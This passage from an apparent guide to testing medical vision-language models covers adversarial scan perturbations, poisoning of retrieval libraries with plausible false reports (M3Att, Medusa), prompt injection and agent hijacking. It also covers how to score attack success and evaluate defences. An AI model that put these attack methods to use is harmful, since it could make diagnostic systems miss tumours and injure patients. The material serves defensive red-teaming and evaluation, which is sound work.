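Some figures also differ between the text and the tables. The text gives a combined score for misdirection and image similarity of 0.408 on GPT-5, against 0.225 for the best rival attack. But the table lists one rival at 0.33, which would make the new attack's score about a quarter higher, not nearly double. The combined score is defined as a geometric mean, but the main tables contain a plain product. For InternVL, with a misdirection score of 0.79 and a similarity of 0.85, the formula gives 0.82, but the table lists 0.67. Comparing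 the misdirection scores directly is safer.

The changes to the images were sometimes visible. Three medical interns rated the quality of the altered images 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the image was still readable, and 5 meant the image was indistinguishable from the original.

### Images and questions that don't belong together

Creating a mismatched image and question requires no computation. Someone might attach the wrong patient's scan by mistake, or an attacker might swap the files. *Medical MLLM is Vulnerable* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) paired harmless medical questions with images of a different type or body part, such as a question about a brain MRI with a chest X-ray. The table shows how often four medical VLMs refused to answer.

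| Model | Matching image | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Flamingo | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| RadFM | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| XrayGLM | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| CheXagent | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The refusal rates hardly changed, which suggests that the models seldom flagged a mismatch, even when the image showed the wrong organ. However, a model could point out the mismatch and still answer, which a refusal rate might not capture. All four models are old, so the result is more useful as a reason to run this test than as a guide to current products.

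Huang and colleagues suggest measuring the similarity between image and text and treating low scores as a warning. Average similarity fell when the images were mismatched, for example from 20.7 to 13.3 for Med-Flamingo and from 12.4 to 9.4 for CheXagent. But on LLaVA-Med, individual scores for mismatched pairs had a standard deviation of about 7, at least as large as these differences. A single cut-off would therefore probably miss many mismatches or reject many genuine pairs. It would be even less likely to catch a liver CT from the wrong patient, because the image would still match a question about the liver.

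For the tumour-board assistant, the tester could replace the CT with a CT of another organ, then with a liver CT from another patient whose name and dates don't match the report. Even a weak system should flag the wrong organ. The second swap is closer to a real filing error, and the assistant can detect it only if the software gives it the identifying details or an earlier scan for comparison.

### False cases in a retrieval library

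Some products search a library of past cases, each an image with its report, and add the closest matches to the prompt. An attacker who can add to the library can plant a false case without touching the patient's files. The image gets the false case retrieved, and the report then misleads the model.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, tested this with a framework called MedThreatRAG. They planted false text, synthetic images or contradictory image-text pairs in a library and asked two VLMs questions about chest X-rays from the IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR collections. The table gives F1 scores at 35% poisoning, the higher of the two levels they tested.

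| Model and collection | No library | Clean library | False images | False text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, IU-Xray | 58.0 | 79.0 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5, MIMIC-CXR | 88.4 | 91.5 | 84.2 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-VL, IU-Xray | 53.6 | 72.5 | 64.1 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR | 75.5 | 86.0 | 76.5 | 72.3 | 68.2 |

The combined attack always caused the largest loss, but that loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses in only one row. For LLaVA-Med-1.5 on MIMIC-CXR, the combined loss was 16.5 points, compared with a sum of 12.4. Zuo and colleagues call the effect of combining the attacks synergistic, but in the other three rows the combined loss was smaller than the sum. On IU-Xray, false text alone caused nearly all of the loss for LLaVA-Med-1.5. It is also unclear whether the mixed condition contained as many false items of each kind as the single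 conditions, which would affect the comparison.

The right baseline for measuring the damage is the model with a clean library, which gives a largest loss of 27.7 points. The paper's discussion instead compares some results with the model without a library. It also gives LLaVA-Med-1.5's F1 score under the combined attack as 47.08, but the table lists that number as precision and the F1 score as 51.36. The scores without a library are still useful to a buyer because they show that, in three of the four rows, a heavily poisoned library left the model worse off than no library, or only slightly better.

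Few attackers could corrupt 35% of a hospital's library, but *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, M3Att, in which the planted entries make up less than 1%. M3Att exploits the similarity between medical images. It sorts a sample of the library's images into 40 groups and perturbs one image per group, by up to 16/255, so that it resembles the group's centre. The perturbed image then closely matches the images of many future patients, so the attacker doesn't need to know what anyone will ask.

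The team found that models often correct or reject blatant errors, so it had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to include errors that a doctor might find plausible, such as describing a severe finding as moderate, naming a similar-looking disease or recommending a later follow-up.

The next table shows their results on pathology images. Scores are rescaled so that 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect, and the scores under attack are averages over two retrieval systems.

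| Model | Bowel tissue, clean | Attacked | Bowel polyps, clean | Attacked | Lymph-node metastases, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 75 | 70 | 39 | 67 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 73 | 69 | 49 | 37 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90 | 77 | 3 | 11 | 75 | 63 |
| Claude 4.5 | 76 | 66 | 68 | 39 | 54 | 45 |

(Gemini 2.5 was barely better than guessing on polyps before the attack, so its higher score afterwards means little.)

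These averages include many patients for whom the system never retrieved a planted case. Among those for whom it did, GPT-5 scored 1 for lymph-node metastases and Claude 4.5 scored 7, both close to guessing, though these patients may have been harder to diagnose than the rest. The systems also retrieved only one case per question, so the model had no genuine case to compare with the false one. A product that retrieves five might be more robust, so a tester should retrieve as many cases as the product does.

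M3Att is the best example here of an attack that needs both altered images and false reports. The system retrieved the false reports less reliably when the team left the planted images unaltered, and its performance also recovered when they kept the altered images but restored the true reports. Filtering out pairs whose image and text did not match made little difference because the planted pairs still matched well.

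An attacker may not need to change the library. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alters only the patient's X-ray, so that the system retrieves genuine reports about the wrong disease. The team tested this with 100 normal chest X-rays and a library with equal numbers of normal and pneumonia reports. They counted an attack as successful when the generated report described pneumonia, and used DeepSeek, another language model, to judge the reports. The table gives success rates for LLaVA-Med with three retrieval models.

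| Budget | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98% | 14% | 48% |
| 8/255 | 98% | 63% | 66% |
| 32/255 | 99% | 87% | 93% |

The retrieval model matters, so testing the VLM alone would miss much of the risk. PMC-CLIP was so vulnerable that older attacks did almost as well as the paper's own at the smallest budget. The paper's headline average of over 90% is less representative, because among the budgets tested for pneumonia, the attack on LLaVA-Med reached that average only at 32/255, a change large enough that a radiologist might well notice it. The attack produced false alarms in healthy patients, but the study did not test whether it could hide a disease.

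Medusa makes it harder to separate image-only runs from combined runs, because altering the scan alone also causes the software to add misleading text to the prompt. That text appears to confirm the altered scan, even though it was retrieved because of the alteration. The tester should therefore save the retrieved cases in every run. If they change when only the scan has changed, repeating the run with the altered scan and the original cases shows how much of the damage came from the change in retrieved cases.

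None of these retrieval studies covers the large models released since mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Choosing the changes for the tumour board

For the four runs, the image and text changes should support the same wrong answer. For the patient with the metastasis, both could point to a harmless cyst. If the altered CT suggests a normal liver while the altered report suggests a primary liver cancer, the changes may partly cancel out, and the combined run would make the model look safer than it is.

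A useful test includes two altered versions of the report, one that leaves out the sentence identifying the metastasis and one that replaces it with a false finding. Both are useful because, in the chest X-ray classifiers, PGD barely affected late fusion when the text was already badly wrong but did great damage when the text was only incomplete. Both versions should read naturally, which a clinician can check on a sample without knowing which reports are altered.

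A fifth run, with the original report and no scan, helps show whether the assistant resists an altered CT scan only because it relies on the report. Running the original scan with no report helps show whether it resists an altered report only because it relies on the scan.

If the product retrieves past cases, the tester can apply the same design by planting a case in a test copy of the library. The case needs four versions: the genuine case, an altered image with the true report, the original image with a false report, and both changes together. For each patient, the tester should record the assistant's answer and whether the system retrieved the planted case, because an unchanged answer is little evidence about the model if the case never reached it.

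How much weight to give the combined run depends on the threat model. The outside clinic could alter both a scan and its report, while someone who can only intercept images could alter just the scan. That second attacker may still benefit if the report happens to be wrong or incomplete. Real referral notes are often brief, so a test that pairs every altered scan with a full, accurate report will miss patients whose notes give the model little information beyond the scan.

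## Scoring the results

After collecting answers to the clean and altered versions of each case, the tester decides what counts as a successful attack. This choice can change which model looks safer.

### Two definitions of attack success

Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the rise in the lesion miss rate. If m₀ is the miss rate on clean inputs and m₁ the miss rate under attack, then

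rise = m₁ − m₀

Other studies use the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. If the model still misses every lesion that it missed without the attack, then

flip rate = (m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀)

The table applies both formulas to the miss rates from the 2025 oncology study.

| Model | Missed, clean | Missed, attacked | Rise | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 35 points | 54% |
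| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40 points | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67 points | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51 points | 86% |

GPT-4o looks much more vulnerable than Reka Core when measured by the rise in missed lesions, but their flip rates are the same. Reka Core missed 41% of the lesions before the attack, so the attack had fewer correct answers to overturn. Claude Sonnet does worse than Claude Opus by the rise but better by the flip rate.

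These flip rates are minimums. If the model, while under attack, found some lesions it had missed before, more of its correct answers must have flipped to produce the same rise in missed lesions. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, the published averages fit any flip rate from 86% to 100%. A tester who has the individual answers can count the flips directly.

A hospital can use the rise in miss rate to estimate how many more tumours it would miss if an attack reached its patients. The flip rate is better for comparing models because it doesn't favour those that already missed many tumours without an attack. Either figure should be reported alongside the miss rates with and without the attack, because a model that missed every tumour would have a rise of zero and an undefined flip rate.

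Some correct answers also flip by chance. The tester can measure this by computing the flip rate between two clean runs. If 8% of correct answers flip without an attack and 30% flip with one, the attack accounts for about 22 percentage points.

The number of attempts matters as well. In a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, one had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the first figure counted the best of 392 answers to each request and the second a single answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

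1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 392 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the attacker had the same number of attempts in both tests.

### How many patients are enough?

If no attack succeeds in n patients, the true success rate may still be well above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, gives a 95% upper limit of

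z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

| Patients, none successfully attacked | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 18 | 18% |
| 52 | 7% |
| 300 | 1.3% |

A test on 18 patients, the size of the oncology study, could therefore miss an attack that works on one patient in six. Showing that the success rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 independent cases with no successes. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 patients would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The Wilson interval is two-sided and slightly stricter, so it requires about 380 cases.

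A flip rate includes only patients whose scans the model reads correctly without the attack. If the model misses 22% of tumours on clean scans, testers need about 385 patients with tumours to get 300 usable ones.

Repeated queries on one image can't make up the number. If the answers about one patient have a correlation of ρ, then m queries on each of n patients are worth about

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

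independent cases. In the skin study, *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, repeated answers under attack agreed almost perfectly, so the extra queries added almost nothing. Several slices from one CT raise the same problem, as do several altered versions of one image. The benchmark by Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025), in *VSF-Med*, contains more than 30,000 attacked variants, but they come from 5,000 radiology images.

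Treating answers about the same lesion as independent is a mistake that can change a conclusion. The skin study reports a clean accuracy of 58% for GPT-5.4, with an interval of 50.5% to 65.8%, which just excludes the 50% expected from guessing. That interval treats 156 answers as independent, although they concern only 52 lesions. If each lesion is scored once, by its majority answer, the interval runs from about 44% to 70%, so GPT-5.4 may have done no better than guessing.

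Testers also need to account for missing answers. In the oncology study, the miss rates under attack are based on 162 answers each for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 104 for Reka Core and 81 for Claude 3 Opus. If answers are more likely to be missing when an attack fails, or when it succeeds, the miss rate will be biased.

### Comparing each patient with themselves

Every patient appears in both the clean and the attacked run, so the statistical test should use the pairs. Suppose a tester attacks the scans of 40 patients with tumours:

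| | Found under attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the clean scan | 22 | 10 |
| Missed on the clean scan | 2 | 6 |

The miss rate rises from 8 in 40 to 16 in 40, or 20 points, and the flip rate is 10 in 32, or 31%. McNemar's test uses only the 12 patients whose result changed. If the attack had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

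p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 0.039

The terms in the bracket count the ways to get zero, one or two changes in the less common direction. A test that treated the two runs as different groups of patients would give a p-value of about 0.09, and the tester might wrongly dismiss the attack.

This test can give a p-value below 0.05 only if at least six patients change, all in the same direction, so three patients per imaging type are too few.

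A tester who tries many attacks will eventually get a low p-value by luck. The skin study made nine main comparisons, so it required a p-value below 0.05/9, or 0.0056, for each. All nine passed easily. In eight of them, 30 to 33 lesions changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right. In the ninth, 30 changed from right to wrong and one changed from wrong to right. The example above, with a p-value of 0.039, would not have met this threshold.

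The skin researchers were less careful with their secondary results. They report that the attacks also worsened estimates of lesion size (78 changes for the worse, 40 for the better, p = 0.0006). They used McNemar's test, which assumes independent pairs, but they pooled three models and three kinds of attack, so one lesion can count up to nine times. The evidence is therefore probably weaker than reported.

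### Which errors matter most

An ASR treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equal. In the skin study, false metadata made all three chatbots wrong about every lesion by majority vote, but the damage differed:

| Model | Correct answers lost | Melanomas newly missed | Moles newly called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 16 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

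Half the lesions in the study were melanomas, a far higher share than most clinics see. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas, and the error rates are the same as in the study. The attack would then make Claude miss 31 more melanomas and raise 621 more false alarms, while Gemini would miss 8 more and raise 950 more false alarms. The attack does more harm to Claude's results than to Gemini's if one missed melanoma is worse than about 14 false alarms. Clinicians may find it hard to say exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma, but they can probably say whether the number is above or below 14.

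The attack makes Gemini miss few additional melanomas here only because Gemini was already missing most of them. Even with severity weights, a report therefore still needs to include the final miss rate.

Free-text answers need to be graded on a scale of harm, because success rates alone can make two attacks look similarly dangerous when one leads to serious harm far more often. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 models with text-only prompt injections and graded each answer from 0 to 4. They count an attack as successful at grade 2 or above, without subtracting a baseline, and separately report the share at grade 3 or above as serious harm. When the false text was in a retrieved document, Qwen-2.5-32B had a success rate of 59% but a serious-harm rate of under 2%. When it was in the user's question, the rates were 79% and 69%.

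Two clinicians who graded 300 of the answers agreed on whether the harm was serious in 97% of cases, but they agreed less closely on the full scale (weighted kappa 0.62). It is therefore safer to base the main result on one threshold and use the full scale for detail. For the tumour-board assistant, a missed metastasis, a tumour on the wrong side and an unsuitable drug should each have a separate line in the results.

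### Imaging types and patient groups

An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the attack nearly always works. Testers should report results by imaging type, tumour size and any patient characteristic that could affect the image, such as skin tone. The skin study included nobody with either of the two darkest of the six standard skin types, so it gives no information about people with those types.

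Small groups produce large differences by chance. In the oncology study, the only statistically significant difference in success rate between imaging types was between ultrasound and CT. Even if every attack fails in a group of ten patients, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends to 28%. It is better to choose a few groups before the test, recruit enough patients for each and report the counts.

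### Confidence and refusals

Success rates measure whether the diagnosis changed, while confidence affects whether anyone would notice. The two need separate scores. A simple measure of overconfidence is

gap = average stated confidence − accuracy

In the skin study, this gap grew from 7 to 69 points for Claude Opus 4.7, from 28 to 88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 14 to 78 for GPT-5.4. Nearly all the growth came from falling accuracy. If a product sends low-confidence answers to a doctor for review, the tester should count how many wrong answers fall below the review threshold. The benchmark *MedQ-Deg* (2026) uses a similar measure for poor-quality scans.

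Refusals are harder to score. Clusmann and colleagues counted them as harmless, which makes sense if a doctor then reads the scan. In an automated screening service, a refusal could delay a diagnosis, which might be the attacker's goal. Suppose the model misreads 20 of 50 attacked scans and refuses to read another 10. The attack's success rate is 40% if refusals count as failed attacks, 60% if they count as successes and 50% if the tester leaves them out. Reporting refusals as a separate category avoids this ambiguity. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a text-only benchmark, likewise scores the adequacy of refusals separately from harmful advice.

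The tester also needs the refusal rate on clean inputs, because a model that often refuses may have a low ASR and still be useless. In the MPIB study, refusal rates on harmless questions ranged from 0% for BioMistral-7B to 38% for Meditron-7B.

### Can a language model score the answers?

A few lines of code can score an answer that must be "benign" or "malignant", but scoring free text requires reading it. If a patient has a metastasis, "no suspicious lesion" and "a lesion, probably a cyst" are both wrong, but in different ways. Many studies use another language model as the judge because it is cheap and fast.

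A judge's mistakes don't cancel out. If a is the true success rate, S the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises (its sensitivity) and C the share of failed attacks that it recognises (its specificity), the judge will report on average

r = S·a + (1 − C)(1 − a)

With S at 90% and C at 70%, a true rate of 10% becomes a reported rate of 36%. Most of the apparent successes are failed attacks that the judge misread. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the formula:

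a = (r + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

To estimate S and C, people must label a sample of the answers the judge scores. With a judge of this quality and a reported rate of 30%, they must label about 200 answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, no matter how many the judge scores.

The correction can fail when the judge makes different mistakes on different models' answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge reports success rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case with biology exam questions. For the judge Mistral Large, S + C − 1 was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B, where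 0 is no better than chance. Applying one model's correction to both can even make the worse model look better. Labels from one product therefore can't validate the judge for another. The judge may also do worse on attacked answers than on clean ones, so both kinds need labels.

Medical judges have similar weaknesses. Lee, Jang and Choi selected a judge that recognised 75% of the most severe harm in a validation set. When they replaced it with Llama-3.1-70B, the ranking of models by serious harm from retrieved text stayed similar (a correlation of 0.86), but it changed much more with Qwen-2.5-32B (0.46).

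The scoring software also couldn't read about 27% of that judge's verdicts in the main test, and the headline figures count these as unsafe. The unreadable verdicts can't have been spread evenly, because some models had serious-harm rates below 2%, so part of the difference between typed and retrieved attacks may come from the judge's formatting errors. The team also published rates that exclude the unreadable verdicts, which are better for comparisons.

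A language model judge is good enough to sort a large number of answers, but clinicians should check a random sample from each tested model and condition, along with every answer the judge marks as serious. They should not know which answers came from attacked scans. In the oncology study, a physician scored every answer, which avoids the problems of an automated judge, but the scoring was not blind.

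### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

Developers can adjust a product until it blocks every attack on a published list, but a real attacker can then try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, most success rates exceeded 90%. The gap is too large to ignore, even though these were text attacks outside medicine and the team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power.

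*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a similar result with a single model. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was controlling software tools such as email. Testers then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Using separate tasks matters because tuning an attack on the test cases would inflate its score.

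In a further test of five tasks, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The 80% result suggests that repetition helps little on some tasks, so applying the formula for k attempts to an average rate can overestimate success. Trying a different attack is more useful than repeating a failed one. Repetition would add even less in the skin study, where the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

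In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and changes the attack in response to what gets through. Suppose the tumour-board assistant has a filter that removes text from scans. The tester gets a description of the filter, sees which altered scans it blocks and revises the others within an agreed number of rounds. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allowed up to ten rounds against each defence. The tester should develop the attacks on one group of patients, then measure their success rate on another group without changing them further.

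The threat model determines how many attempts are realistic. Someone who alters a patient's disc may get only one attempt, but someone with an account on the same product can practise on other scans first. A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing versions of a product, since an adaptive test changes each time. A low attack success rate in an adaptive test also depends on the testers' skill and time, so the report needs to include both.

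### What existing benchmarks cover

*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) points out that standard medical question sets such as PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD are built on the assumption that users are neutral. High scores on these sets are little help in judging safety. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) compares two versions of a family of medical vision-language models, one with extra training against misleading inputs. The two scored almost the same on standard questions, but the version with the extra training did consistently better on misleading ones. GPT-5.2's performance dropped significantly on misleading questions, especially those with false captions.

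Scores also depend on the task. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested models including MedGemma 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on 40 kinds of image change across eight imaging types. Performance fell by less than 7% when models wrote captions, but by more than 60% when fine-tuned models had to locate something in the image. A buyer should look for results on the task the product will perform.

| Benchmark | Requirements it meets | What a tester still needs |
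|---|---|---|
| *VSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan | Deliberate attacks on radiology images, including prompt injection | Counts of missed tumours, with each original image as one case |
| EchoBench, Yuan and colleagues | Wrong suggestions from users, results by specialty | A baseline to subtract, severity of harm |
| Rare anatomy, Mayer and colleagues | Matched typical cases, errors without an attacker | Tumours and deliberate attacks |
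| *MedQ-Deg* | Three levels of image damage set by radiologists, confidence | Deliberate attacks |
| *MedFM-Robust* | A wide range of imaging types and tasks | Attacks that target a diagnosis |
| *Aloe-Vision* | Standard and misleading inputs compared | Severity of harm |
| *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi | Severity, refusals, a check by clinicians | Images |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | Harm and refusals scored separately | Images and planted text |

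*VSF-Med* comes closest to the attacks in question, but it reports results in standard deviations. GPT-4o's score for prompt injection shifted by 0.28 standard deviations, and a hospital can't work out from that how many diagnoses changed. None of the eight appears to adapt its attacks to the product under test. All came out by June 2026, before models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A hospital can use the eight to reject a weak product early, but it still needs its own test to approve one.

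### Reporting checklist

- **System:** give the product and model versions, the test dates, the settings and any defences that were switched on.
- **Threat model:** state what the attacker could alter, what they knew and how many attempts they had.
- **Cases:** give the number of independent patients, how the diagnosis was confirmed, and how many patients the model read correctly without an attack.
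- **Success:** write out the definition of ASR, and print the clean and attacked miss rates, the rise and the flip rate.
- **False alarms:** report them separately, using patients without a tumour.
- **Chance:** include the flip rate between two clean runs and the results with harmless changes.
- **Uncertainty:** give confidence intervals based on patients, the counts that changed in each direction, a paired test and the number of comparisons.
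- **Severity:** have clinicians set the scale and any weights before they see the results.
- **Groups:** give counts and intervals for each imaging type and patient group, and name the groups that were missing.
- **Confidence:** report it before and after the attack, apart from the success rate.
- **Refusals, warnings and missing answers:** count each separately, for clean and attacked inputs.
- **Scoring:** say who or what scored the answers and whether they were blind to the attack. For an automated judge, give its sensitivity and specificity for each model and condition.
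- **Adaptive test:** report fixed and adapted attacks separately, with the testers' knowledge of the defence, their time and their number of attempts.
- **Records:** keep every input as the model received it and every full answer, so that others can rescore them.

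## Testing defences and the clinician's check

Testing a defence takes four runs for each patient, because the clean scan and the attacked scan are each run with the defence off and on. The attacked scans show how much the defence protects, and the clean scans show how much it worsens normal results. Suppose a filter for the tumour-board assistant stops half of all planted text but also hides the liver lesion in one scan in twenty. It could cause more missed tumours than it prevents, because attacks are probably rare and the filter acts on every scan.

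### Filtering text out of files and images

Metadata is the easiest text to remove. The software copies the pixels into a new file with a neutral name and passes on only the header fields in a short approved list. A false diagnosis in any other field can't reach the model, whatever its wording. No test of this defence on a medical VLM appears to have been published, but a tester can check it with the same harmless codes that show which header fields reach the model.

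Stripping the header can remove useful details, such as the side of the body, the slice thickness and the date of the scan. Without dates, the tumour-board assistant might confuse a new CT with an old one. The approved list should favour numbers and fixed codes over free text, because a field such as the study description can hold a planted sentence. An attacker could still swap "left" for "right" in a permitted field.

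Removing words from the picture is harder. Software paints over any text that a detector finds, but the VLM may be able to read text that the detector misses. If the detector finds letters down to 12 pixels tall and the VLM can read them down to 8, an attacker can use 10. Testers can measure this gap by planting the same false finding in text of several sizes and contrasts, then recording how often the software detects it and how often the diagnosis changes. The detector should also check the resized copy, because some hidden words become readable only after resizing.

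Akbasli and colleagues recommend that hospitals treat text in images as untrusted input, but they tested only a prompt as a defence, not masking. Clusmann and colleagues didn't test masking in their oncology and pen-mark studies either.

### When the masked text was needed

Some of the text a mask removes is useful. In the pen-mark study, Clusmann and colleagues found case numbers, institution names, lymph-node counts and tumour sizes written on slides. In the German institutes, 45% of marked slides, or about 8% of all slides, had ink on or around the tissue. Masking that ink could hide the tissue under it or remove the outline of an area chosen for genetic testing. On an X-ray, a mask might remove the letter that marks the left or right side.

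In the earlier example, the pathologist's note is right 95% of the time and the model 60%. Over 1,000 slides, a model that copies the note gives 950 correct answers, and masking the note reduces this to 600. That loss is worthwhile only if the hospital wants an independent second reading.

The software could instead run the model with and without the text and flag any case where the diagnosis changes. At those rates, it would flag 41% of slides, although the note is right in 93% of disagreements. If the model were as accurate as the note, the software would flag only 9.5% of slides, and half of the flagged notes would be wrong. This check is therefore practical only with a model that reads tissue well. With a weaker model, it's better to remove the note from the image and show it to the clinician separately, with its source.

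### Signing images at the scanner

A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed a file since the scanner produced it. The scanner computes a short code from the contents of the file and signs the code with a secret key. The hospital's software recomputes the code and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one signed pixel has changed, the check fails.

The RSNA release on fake X-rays proposes attaching signatures automatically when a technologist captures an image, and embedding identity data in the image itself, but it gives no test results. The DICOM standard already has a way to store digital signatures, so a buyer can ask whether the scanners create them and whether the VLM's software checks them.

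For the tumour-board assistant, a signature could reveal that someone altered the CT between the outside clinic and the hospital. It wouldn't reveal pen marks on a slide, a sticker on a camera lens or a false passage in the guideline library. Resizing also changes the pixels, so the software has to check the signature before it converts the scan, and nothing protects the converted copy afterwards. A tester can submit five files:

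| File | What the product should do |
|---|---|
| One pixel changed | Reject it |
| One header field changed | Reject it, or the signature covers only the pixels |
| Signature removed | Warn the user, and never treat the file as verified |
| Another patient's correctly signed scan | Detect that the identity is wrong |
| An old scan from before signing began | Follow a rule that the hospital has set in advance |

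The main drawback of rejecting every unsigned scan is that the hospital loses older images that doctors need for comparison. But if it accepts unsigned scans without question, an attacker can delete the signature.

### Cleaning the image

Cleaning is meant to destroy an adversarial perturbation before it affects the model's output. The software might add random noise, compress the image or run it through a network trained to remove noise. The overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes other methods that clean the encoder's vectors instead, and one that adds a second perturbation to counter the attacker's. None of these methods requires retraining the model, so a hospital could add them to a product it has already bought.

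Ghosh and colleagues tested their MedFocusLeak attack against Gaussian noise and ComDefend, which compresses an image and rebuilds it with neural networks. The table compares the approximate misdirection scores they report under these defences with those from their main experiment.

| Model | Attack | No defence | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MedFocusLeak | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | M-Attack | 0.66 | 0.42 |
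| BioMedLlama-Vision | MedFocusLeak | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | M-Attack | 0.56 | 0.21 |

MedFocusLeak remained stronger than M-Attack under these defences, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it is robust to them. But cleaning cut its score by about a third on Qwen and by more than half on BioMedLlama-Vision. In the text, they don't say which of the two defences produced these figures. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they discuss only how closely the altered images resembled the originals, which doesn't show whether the diagnosis changed.

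These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the team doesn't describe adapting the attack to it. When Wang and colleagues included blurring in their attack on pathology models, most of the protection from blurring disappeared. A tester should likewise include whatever cleaning the product uses in the attack.

Cleaning can also erase real detail, such as the tiny calcium deposits that may be the only sign of a breast cancer. Testers should therefore report miss rates on unattacked scans by lesion size, since an average dominated by large tumours would hide this loss.

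### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway. In the notation used for PGD, the aim is to find

the θ that minimises the average over all examples of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, q, y) that an allowed δ can cause ]

PGD estimates the inner part, so every training step requires a new attack. This makes training slow, and the model may learn to resist only the kind of attack it was trained on.

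*SafeMed-R1* applied this to Qwen3-VL-4B, using about 89,000 image-question pairs from eight types of imaging. One version of the model answered directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning first and had a second training stage that rewarded good reasoning.

| Version | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | None | 78% | 60% |
| Direct answer | Ordinary | 95% | 26% |
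| Direct answer | Adversarial | 93% | 82% |
| Written reasoning | Ordinary | 94% | 25% |
| Written reasoning | Adversarial | 91% | 84% |

The paper describes a gain of 59 percentage points for the reasoning version over a model that ordinary fine-tuning had made much more fragile. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the gain under attack is 25 points, which is still large. The paper also suggests that reasoning itself improves robustness. However, the reasoning version had an extra stage of adversarial training, which could explain its small advantage.

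Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 percentage points on average, but the change varied by imaging type. For the reasoning version, accuracy fell from 97% to 90% on ultrasound and rose from 91% to 94% on photographs of the retina. A hospital that mainly uses ultrasound would therefore see a much larger drop than the average.

The test used only PGD attacks on images. It didn't include attacks on text, attacks on both together, or attacks designed to disrupt the model's reasoning. A vendor that advertises adversarial training should therefore show results for an attack it did not use in training.

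### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The usual approach is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and takes the model's most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the share of copies that give the winning answer and p₂ the share that give the runner-up, the answer can't change for any alteration smaller than

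R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

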